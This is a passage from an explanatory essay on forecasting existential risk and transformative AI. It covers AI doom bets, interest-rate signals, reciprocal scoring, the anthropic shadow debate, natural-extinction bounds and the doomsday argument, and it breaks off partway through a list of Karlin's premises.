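A bet can avoid the payout problem if the person who expects extinction gets the money in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but he could not collect in that case. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he would lose his money either way.

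The bet works like a loan, so its terms don't imply that Yudkowsky gave doom at least a 50% chance. Ordinary loans also go unpaid if the world ends, a point the economist Scott Sumner raised in the comments by asking about his mortgage. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation. If the world survived, he would have owed about $129 in 2030, adjusted for inflation, compared with $200 under the bet. He would have owed nothing either way if the world ended, so the bank loan is better however likely doom is. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

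Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even weaker evidence. He wrote that it did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had recently lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Commenters noted that the sum was trivial and that one side might forget or fail to pay. One added that Yudkowsky's views about AI could affect his creditworthiness, since people who expect the world to end have less reason to prepare to repay debts.

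Another bet tests more directly whether humanity can survive AI. A commenter said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world is not destroyed. Yudkowsky keeps the $10 if no such AI appears, so the bet still depends on both whether the AI arrives and how dangerous it is. A pair of bets, one on arrival and one on arrival with survival, would separate the two better.

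### What interest rates can show

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to infer what investors believe about AI. If many people expected the world to end and borrowed more as a result, these rates would rise. Bonds pay only if people survive, but buyers give up money today, so the price can reflect the chance that nobody will be alive to collect.

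They start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now and repay when money matters less to them. People who expect to die have little reason to save, which raises ρ. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the 2% rate to about 7%.

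Expectations of extinction and of rapid growth therefore both raise interest rates. A 7% rate could mean that investors expect a 5% yearly chance of extinction or 6% growth. Interest rates are thus a poor measure of whether humanity will survive AI, but they may be a good measure of whether investors expect transformative AI at all. In the essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

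Their data, from inflation-linked bonds (whose payments rise with prices) and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, show that real interest rates were higher when expected growth was higher. However, the data come from ordinary times, when growth varied by a few percentage points, and the argument extends this relationship to growth of 30% a year.

The 31% figure also assumes certainty. In the same theory, a dollar paid to people who have become extremely rich is worth almost as little as a dollar paid after extinction. A 30-year bond's value therefore comes mostly from futures with neither extinction nor explosive growth. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of either before the bond matured, its price would fall by at most half, which would add about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly rate. A 20% chance would add at most 0.7 points. Ordinary changes in government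 borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a rise of that size.

Chow and his co-authors list several cases in which growth might not raise interest rates. For example, AI might create so many desirable new goods that extra money stays valuable, or people might care mainly about how rich they are compared with others. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise rates. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers rates, because people want safe savings in case they lose out.

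Caleb Maresca's models show that expecting transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and their expectations push rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper of his, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca concludes that people should be cautious about reading long-term bond yields as forecasts of transformative AI. Given his results and the small effect of uncertain events, low rates are only weak evidence against early AI and even weaker evidence against a high risk of extinction.

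### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with good forecasting records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Whoever comes closest gets the largest prize. The organisers can pay it the same week they collect the forecasts, so the possibility of extinction decades later doesn't affect the incentive.

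Forecasters could still agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and nobody could gain by switching to a different number. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, their best choice is to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people settle on when they can't communicate but expect the others to be trying to match them too.

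Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, a ranking that could never be checked directly against real outcomes.

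Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for forecasts of existential risk. Its main weakness for such forecasts is that it rewards people for predicting what the other group believes, even if they think the group is wrong. For example, when forecasting extinction by 2100 from causes other than engineered pathogens, people scored against the 2022 tournament's superforecasters would do best to say about 1%, and people scored against its experts would do best to say about 5%, whatever they believed themselves.

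Karger and colleagues answer this objection by choosing forecasters with strong records, who should share little bias. That is reasonable for questions like those on which they earned their records, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Private information is a smaller problem. A forecaster might leave out an important fact because she doubts the other team knows it, but if each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

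### Track records in surviving worlds

Only survivors can compile forecasters' track records. Suppose humanity faces ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. One forecaster correctly says 10% each time, and another says 0%. Humanity survives all ten in about 35% of histories, and in every one of those the second forecaster has the better record. This example doesn't settle whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence that the dangers were small.

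Survival also distorts the record of forecasts of when AI will arrive, much as cancelling forecasts after a halt does. In the example where AI kills everyone in 20% of cases, survivors would see AI arrive in only 57.9% of the cases where a forecaster had correctly given it a 63.2% chance. If AI always killed everyone, every survivor would find that the people who predicted early AI had been wrong. A commenter made this point about Manifold's market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe ...*, which its creator plans to settle with a poll in 2100 on how much AI risk people should have seen in 2023. He argued that if AGI means doom, the poll can take place only in a world without AGI.

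Conditioning on survival matters when the risk of extinction before the scoring date is large and depends on the forecast event. It hardly matters for a forecast of chip production in 2027. It also matters little for the date of an AI that automates coding, if dangerous systems arrive at least a few months later, because someone can record the result before then. Even terrible disasters can count in a forecaster's record as usual if they leave survivors.

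Forecasters can therefore be tested on earlier and milder events, but such tests may not resolve much disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people who disagreed about the danger looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer. A typical pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

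## What past survival can show about future risk

Forecasters usually estimate the chance of a war, pandemic or crash by counting how often such events have happened before. Only survivors can do the counting, so their records will never include an event that killed everyone. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that historical records make the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are. Others think survivors can treat the records like any other evidence.

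### How the anthropic shadow would arise

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the proposed underestimation its name. The calculation behind it comes from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, all inhabited by early humans. Each planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some long period, and humanity there has a 10% chance of surviving if it happens.

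On 500 planets there is no eruption, and everyone lives. On the other 500 there is one, and humanity survives on only 50. People therefore exist afterwards on 550 planets, and on 50 of those, or 9.1%, they find the eruption in their past. In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q, the share of survivors who find it in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

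Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption at 9.1% would be underestimating it by a factor of 5.5, and the error is larger for deadlier events. If humanity could not survive a catastrophe, no survivor would find one in their past, however often it happened. For events of that kind, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The eruption example is based on Toba, a volcano in Indonesia that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, according to one hypothesis, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. The same reasoning applies to asteroids. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, humans would not be here to find the crater.

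Ćirković and colleagues think the anthropic shadow affects estimates only for dangers that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain, and for which the evidence comes mainly from Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and those observations don't depend on Earth having escaped disaster.

### Why survival may be evidence of safety

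The opposing argument starts from the ordinary rule of evidence that an observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Humanity was more likely to survive if the risk was low, so knowing that it survived should make people think a low risk more likely.

Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 1% or 0.1%, and both are equally likely at the start. Humanity has a 44.8% chance of surviving 80 years at the higher rate and a 92.3% chance at the lower one. After 80 years of survival, the higher rate has a probability of 33% and the lower rate 67%, so the average yearly risk has fallen from 0.55% to 0.39%. The change is modest because 80 years is a short time to test a risk of 1% a year.

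A defender of the anthropic shadow would object that anyone asking the question was bound to find that humanity had survived, whatever the risk. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* answers this objection with an example from Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. If he pulls the trigger and lives, the chance that he picked the safer gun is 5 in 6. This inference is valid even though he could not have lived to observe the other outcome.

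Jessica Taylor applies the same reasoning to the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She supposes that a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, depending on human nature and the political systems involved, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Humanity then survives in 1% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the safer ones, so survivors should give odds of 90 to 1 that their world was one of the safer ones.

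Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* argues from the rules that people would want to follow. A player faces a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero, and she dies if it lands on one. She must forecast each toss, and a friend receives a prize for her accuracy whether or not she lives. After seven zeros, a player who thinks she has learned nothing from surviving still gives a 25% chance of death on the next toss, while one who updates in the ordinary way gives 1 in 258. Before the game starts, the player can calculate that ordinary updating will earn her friend more, so she would want to commit to it. Letting only survivors collect the prize would not justify the 25% forecast, because the best forecast would then be zero.

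### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) explains why both arguments can look right. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of possible eruptions, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both know how many times supervolcanoes have erupted on Earth and that no eruption ended life there.

Jill could have discovered that Earth was dead, so she learns something from finding it alive. She should estimate the chance of an eruption from the number of past eruptions, as she would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. Jack has the same facts and also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but Thomas sees no reason why that should affect his estimate.

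Ćirković's formula takes a known chance of eruption and gives the record that survivors will typically find. Jack must instead infer the chance from the record. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is equally likely to be 50% or 1 in 11, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Jack looks back over eleven periods and finds one eruption.

If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 rather than 50%, humanity is about 281 times as likely to survive eleven periods, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly kill everyone. Among survivors, however, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 50%, because most survivors find no eruptions in their record if the chance is 1 in 11. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance. Jill would get the same odds if she ignored survival and treated the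 eruptions as coin tosses.

The shadow argument uses the 3.9 but leaves out the 281. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal is evidence about how deadly eruptions are, but no further evidence about how often they happen.

The same reasoning applies to the two forecasters who faced ten separate dangers. One correctly gave each danger a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the other gave each 0%. Survivors should treat their survival as evidence for the second forecaster, but only by about 3 to 1, because humanity had a 35% chance of surviving all ten if the first was right.

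### The assumption that separates the two sides

The two sides disagree about whether people estimating risk can take it for granted that someone is alive today to read the record. If they can, past survival is no evidence about risk, because they have already assumed it. If they can't, the existence of observers today is evidence against high risk, because high risk would have made their existence unlikely.

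Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked the ten when they were young and they had all reached 100, he would have strong evidence that the diet was healthy. Earth resembles the second group, unless something selected it because it had survived.

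A large universe does not supply that selection for catastrophes. If there are enough planets, some will escape even an extreme danger, and everyone who wonders about it will live on one of them. But high risk still makes it unlikely that Earth in particular survived, no matter how many other planets there are. An anthropic shadow would follow only if a person assumed that he was bound to exist somewhere, on whichever planets survived. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that selection can explain why the universe seems fine-tuned for life, but only if a large number of worlds actually exist.

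Thomas admits that others will dispute one of his choices. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and on some theories a person's own identity is evidence about that number. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and shouldn't give this up because of strange cases in which someone has no idea who they are. Taylor's post shows that the two best-known theories, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, both give odds of 90 to 1 in the Cold War example. They would give different odds only if the possibilities that remained after the Cold War contained different numbers of people.

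King points out a gap in his own argument. He could not have chosen a rule before the Cold War, because he had not been born. He thinks it would be very unnatural to suppose that the danger changed when he was born, which is reasonable but doesn't prove that the danger stayed the same.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow. He argues that survival bias may make people overestimate, by a factor of 10 to 100, how long Earth will stay habitable. He adds that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it. That conclusion depends on taking one's own existence for granted. Anyone who counts survival as evidence has no such reason to think a catastrophe is overdue, although there may be physical reasons to worry about a particular danger. The critics have the better argument, but forecasters can avoid the dispute by looking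 for evidence that both sides accept.

### Two bounds on natural catastrophes

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence of this kind. Some of the disasters they considered would be visible from a safe distance. If planets often collapsed into black holes, for example, astronomers might expect to find some that had. The hardest case is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the destruction spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

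They used the date of Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since few regions of space would survive long enough for observers to appear later. Suppose a disaster struck each region once every billion years on average. A region would then be about 150 times as likely to survive until 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang as to survive until 9.1 billion years after it, when Earth formed.

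Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion. Thomas thinks they discarded evidence unnecessarily. If they had simply counted the 13.7 billion years that this part of the universe has survived, their 95% lower limit would have been about 4.5 billion years.

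The result matters for the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had hit Earth and the Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues replied that any observer would have to find that Earth had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound doesn't rely on Earth's survival. If nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, the bound puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

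Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human survival to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been constant at 1 in 87,000 a year, the species would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. They therefore conclude that the yearly risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

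They then tested whether the shadow could have distorted these figures. A species can date its own fossils only after it develops science, and if that always takes a long time, every species that does so will find a long past. In their first model, early humans have the same chance of developing science each year. Even if this would normally take billions of years, the limits change by less than a factor of two.

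The effect is small because a high risk of extinction leaves a species little time to develop science. If species typically die out after 1,000 years, the few that develop science will mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, so they will find a short past, unlike ours.

The distortion becomes severe only if science can never arrive early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years, every species that reached it would have survived at least that long, however high its risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. It became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it in Africa date from 164,000 years ago. Thomas would not correct for the distortion even in this case, since a species that needed 200,000 safe years and got them has learned that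 its risk was low.

Evidence from other species also supports the limit. The highest estimate for mammals is about one extinction per 560,000 years for each species, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Those figures would be much the same whether or not humans had been lucky to survive.

Natural extinction therefore hardly matters to a forecast of transformative AI. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would lower the probability of arrival within a decade by about 0.01 percentage points. The record is too short to set such a low limit on the risk from dangers that people have created. By the same method, 80 years of living with nuclear weapons show only that the annual risk of extinction from them is probably below 2.9%, which still allows for a high risk.

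### Wars, pandemics, crashes and halts

The events most likely to delay AI leave plenty of people alive to record them. Even if Ćirković's argument were entirely correct, it would barely change estimates of how often such events happen. The size of the correction depends mainly on the chance that humanity survives:

| Chance that humanity survives the event | Correction if the event had a 50% chance of happening | Correction if the event is very rare |
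|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.005 times | 1.01 times |
| 90% | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.5 times | 10 times |

Very few past disasters came close to causing human extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Even the Toba eruption may not have come close. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no population decline at the time.

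For pandemics, the small number of cases is a much larger problem than the shadow. The base rate of about 3.7% a year comes from only four events, the respiratory pandemics since 1918 that each killed at least a million people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Correcting for the shadow would change the rate by far less than a tenth of a percentage point, because none of the four came close to killing everyone.

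David Manheim, who has studied estimates of natural pandemic risk, worries about how far past patterns apply to the present, partly because of selection effects. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report his view in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks. The concern about selection effects has some merit for a disease that could end the species, but modern air travel and the ability to engineer viruses matter more for one that closes laboratories for a year.

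Stock-market crashes and government bans kill hardly anyone directly, so the fact that humans have survived does not bias the records of them. A forecaster can use past bans to estimate how often governments halt a technology without correcting for survival, but deciding which technologies resemble AI is difficult.

### Nuclear near-misses

The risk from nuclear war is harder to estimate from the historical record. Such a war could kill a large part of humanity, but no two nuclear powers have ever fought one, so forecasters have to rely on near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, those odds would put the risk of extinction that year at over four times their almost certain upper limit on the annual risk from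 natural causes.

Some people think near-misses show that war is likely, since it so nearly happened, while others think they show that the safeguards work. Both can be true, because the number of near-misses is evidence about how often something goes wrong, and the kind of incident that could start a war may still rarely lead to one, as the absence of war suggests.

Suppose there have been ten serious near-misses (an invented number), and that all had the same chance of causing a nuclear war, either 10% or 1%. If the two are equally likely at the start, the probability that the chance was 10% falls from 50% to 27.8% after all ten end peacefully. The average chance of war per incident falls from 5.5% to 3.5%. A forecaster who had expected only two such incidents in the period might still raise her overall estimate of the risk, because they were five times as common as she expected.

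The shadow makes little difference to this calculation if people would probably survive a nuclear war. Suppose someone accepts the shadow argument in full and thinks a nuclear war would leave observers in 90% of cases. Most histories with a war would then contain people who remember it, so the absence of one from our own history is still evidence for the lower chance. The probability that the higher chance is correct becomes 29.0% instead of 27.8%. It would stay at 50% only if nuclear war always caused extinction.

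Taylor passes on a related point from Michael Vassar. If nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most people would live after at least one such war, and we should expect to find its ruins.

Hidden safeguards make it harder to infer risk from past survival than does the fact that nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe. In a comment on *Anthropically Blind*, a reader imagines several coins that must all land badly before anyone dies. If nobody can see one of the coins, a long run of survival may show very little about it. A nuclear war might likewise require a false alarm, a tense political moment and a commander who believes the alarm. If the first two have never coincided, we can learn almost nothing from decades of peace about whether a commander would believe the alarm. King replied that the problem has nothing to do with death, since it would also arise if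 the coins opened a box with a diamond in it.

King also thinks an extraordinary run of lucky escapes should make people suspect that something is protecting them and will probably go on doing so. For nuclear weapons, the protection could be as mundane as officers who distrust their instruments. That is a reason for some confidence as long as those officers stay in charge, but not if governments replace them with automatic systems.

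Beard and colleagues review work by Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. They also cite Gordon Woo, who recommends sometimes working out how near-misses of any kind could have ended differently, because the record is likely to underrepresent very rare events. Both methods require someone to judge how close each incident came to war, and that judgement can easily change the answer tenfold, far more than the shadow would.

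### Whether evolution shows that AI is easy to build

The same kind of selection effect also affects estimates of how hard transformative AI is to build. Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before aeroplanes.

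Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, accept that evolution produced human intelligence, but question whether this shows that intelligence evolves easily. Human-level intelligence may eventually evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation that asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet.

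This effect is stronger than the one in the Cold War example. People who lived before the Cold War would have existed even if it had ended in extinction, whereas a planet where intelligence never evolved has no observers at all. Someone who reasons as if they were a random member of all the observers who exist will therefore learn something from surviving the Cold War, but may learn nothing from the fact that humans evolved.

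The self-indication assumption instead implies that intelligence probably evolves easily, because more observers exist if it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may dislike reaching this conclusion almost without looking at the evidence. They find that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument moderately or not at all, depending on which theory of observers is right.

Some biological evidence is unaffected by the selection effect. Humans could have existed whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so those animals' abilities are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from something like a flatworm, and Shulman takes this as a sign that evolution can fairly easily produce their level of intelligence from such an ancestor. The last step to human intelligence might still be very hard. The ancestor might also have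 had an unusually adaptable nervous system, one that our existence required and that would be rare on other planets.

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, engineers might not be able to copy the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and a century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

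The existence of human intelligence is therefore weak evidence that AI is easy to build, although it proves that intelligence is physically possible. Forecasters also need this argument less than in 2012, because they can now measure how quickly AI systems are improving.

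## Arguments from the number of future observers

Some philosophers and physicists try to use the number of people who have lived so far to predict how long humanity will last. The blogger Anatoly Karlin argues that the huge number of people who may live in the distant future makes a war that delays AI more likely now. If either argument worked, forecasters would have to change their predicted dates for transformative AI even without new evidence about chips, laws or armies.

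### Ten rooms or a thousand

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You wake up knowing all this and find the number 7 on your door. What is the chance that the coin landed heads? *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) compares the two main answers.

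People who accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist. Before looking at the door, they give heads a probability of 50%, because the coin was fair. A number from 1 to 10 was certain after heads but had only a 1% chance after tails, so when they see the 7, they raise the probability of heads to 99%.

People who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) also treat their own existence as evidence. A thousand people would wake up after tails and ten after heads, so they give tails a 99% probability before looking at the door. The low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which brings the probability of tails back to 50%.

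Olum illustrates the disagreement with a large pool of volunteers. If an experimenter draws people from the pool at random, ten if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, a volunteer who gets a place has evidence for tails, and the final answer is 50%. If she instead promises the volunteer a place however the coin lands, the final answer is 99%. Olum thinks being born is like the random draw, since nothing guaranteed that any particular person would exist.

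SSA also requires a reference class, the set of observers you imagine being drawn from. Suppose tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. Under SSA, a human in room 7 should assign heads a probability of 99% if chimpanzees belong to the class, but 50% if they don't. Under SIA, the probability is 50% either way. Olum objects that SSA's answer depends on how clever chimpanzees are, even for someone who already knows he isn't one.

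### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie applied the reasoning behind SSA to the order in which people are born. Suppose humanity will either die out fairly soon, after 200 billion births in total, or last much longer and reach 200 trillion. A woman who gives the early end only a 1% chance then considers that she is roughly the 100-billionth human. If she could equally well have been any human, that place is 1,000 times as likely in the smaller population. The probability of an early end becomes

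0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

or 91%. Her exact place doesn't matter as long as it is below 200 billion, so it makes no difference that estimates of the number of people born so far vary from about 60 billion to 100 billion.

Another version estimates an upper limit on the number of humans who will ever live, instead of choosing between two totals. If 60 billion people have been born so far, and they are probably at least 5% of all the humans who will ever live, then the total will probably never exceed 1.2 trillion. *Our Infinite Predecessors* (2022) calculates that humanity would reach that limit in about eight thousand years at the current 140 million births a year.

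The physicist J. Richard Gott used time instead. He reasoned that we have a 95% chance of not living in the first or last 2.5% of humanity's existence. Since our species is about 200,000 years old, it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. When he counted births instead of years, he found that the current birth rate was unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years.

Olum checked Gott's method against 20 years of Broadway shows. For a show that has been open for four days, the method gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the true figure was 78%. One reason is that Gott ignored that people are more likely to come across a long-running show than a short one. He also started from an unrealistic assumption about how long shows last. The two errors partly cancel for shows that have run for a while, which helps explain why many of his predictions succeeded.

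### What SIA fixes and what it costs

SIA removes the doomsday argument completely. The larger population has 1,000 times as many people, so by SIA a person is 1,000 times as likely to find herself in it, but she is 1,000 times less likely to have any particular place in its birth order. The two factors cancel, and the chance of an early end returns to 1%, or whatever the evidence about wars, diseases and AI initially suggested.

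The main objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Most people think she should wait for the experiment.

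Olum largely accepts the philosopher's reasoning, but suggests that a theory might start out less plausible the more observers it implies. He compares this with a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to return more tomorrow. You would refuse whether he promised $10 or $10 million, so you must find the larger promise much less believable. If the same is true of universes, the two theories end up about equally likely. But this defence could also undo the cancellation that Olum needs. If a future with 1,000 times as many humans starts out 1,000 times less plausible for that reason alone, an early end is likely again.

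*Is Many Likelier Than Few?* calls SIA an ad hoc assumption with strange consequences. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reject Olum's defence of SIA in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, but still think the doomsday argument is inconclusive. One can hold both views by choosing a narrow reference class. If the class contains only people born before 2100, for example, trillions of later people do not affect the calculation.

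SSA with a wide reference class also has an implausible consequence. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage Earth without killing everyone. Governments commit to colonising space if it explodes and to staying on Earth if it doesn't. If the totals are again 200 trillion people with colonisation and 200 billion without, SSA reduces the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. Olum points out that this reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded and the light had not yet reached us. A plan for space colonies can't change whether a star blew up, so this seems a stronger reason to reject SSA than the presumptuous philosopher is to reject SIA.

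Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces much of the dispute to an unstated assumption about how observers are selected. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 and 2, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 6. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a 2 should assign a 75% chance to having picked the smaller urn. But if two full cellblocks are numbered the same way, a prisoner in a cell numbered 2 should assign only a 50% chance to being in the smaller block, because each block has one such cell. The doomsday argument requires a selection like the first, in which one possible world becomes real and then a person is drawn from it. Garisto calls the full set of assumptions needed "somewhat unreasonable".

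### From birth order to a yearly risk

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) uses the doomsday argument to estimate an annual extinction risk of about 0.2%. If r people have been born so far, Simpson's formula puts the chance that humanity ends within the next B births at B / (B + r). With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year, the risk in the coming year is 0.14%, and allowing for uncertainty about the number of past births raises it slightly. He estimates a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the century and a 50% chance that it will last another 700 years or so.

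Simpson notes that his estimate is only slightly more optimistic than two other estimates of the risk by 2100: 50% from the astronomer Martin Rees and 19% from a study by Sandberg and Bostrom. This similarity is weak support for his formula, because the formula would give the same answer if nuclear weapons had never been invented.

Simpson claims that his result holds even for people who accept SIA. He argues that a universe with many observers could contain a few enormous civilisations or many small ones, so favouring universes with more observers gives no reason to expect our civilisation to be large. His calculation treats the total number of observers as unrelated to the size of a typical civilisation. A universe where civilisations grow to 200 trillion people must then have only a thousandth as many civilisations as one where they stop at 200 billion. It seems more natural for the number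 of civilisations to depend on how many planets are suitable for life. Both universes then contain the same number of people who are the 100-billionth born in their civilisation, and SIA cancels the doomsday effect as before.

The choice between years and births matters even more. Gott's reasoning gives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.0005% when applied to 200,000 years of human history, and 0.2%, 400 times as high, when applied to 70 billion births. Someone who accepts SIA would not add anything to her existing estimate of the risk. Carter and Leslie's version can make early extinction almost certain but does not give a date for it.

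Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin conclude in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that if many other civilisations exist, SSA is a reason to expect most civilisations to be short-lived, but no reason to expect anything especially bad on Earth. They suggest worrying more that asteroids are common in all solar systems than that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth. By the same reasoning, a person might raise the probability that AI is dangerous for any civilisation that builds it, but not the probability of a war over a particular island.

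### Karlin's argument for a war before AI

Karlin starts from future observers too, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He grants that his argument "could just be false". It has four steps:

- Worlds that survive AGI go on to contain far more observer-moments, or brief stretches of someone's experience, than worlds that don't.
- We should reason as if our present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, so we probably live in a world that survives.
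- AGI is near, and most worlds that build it this soon are destroyed.
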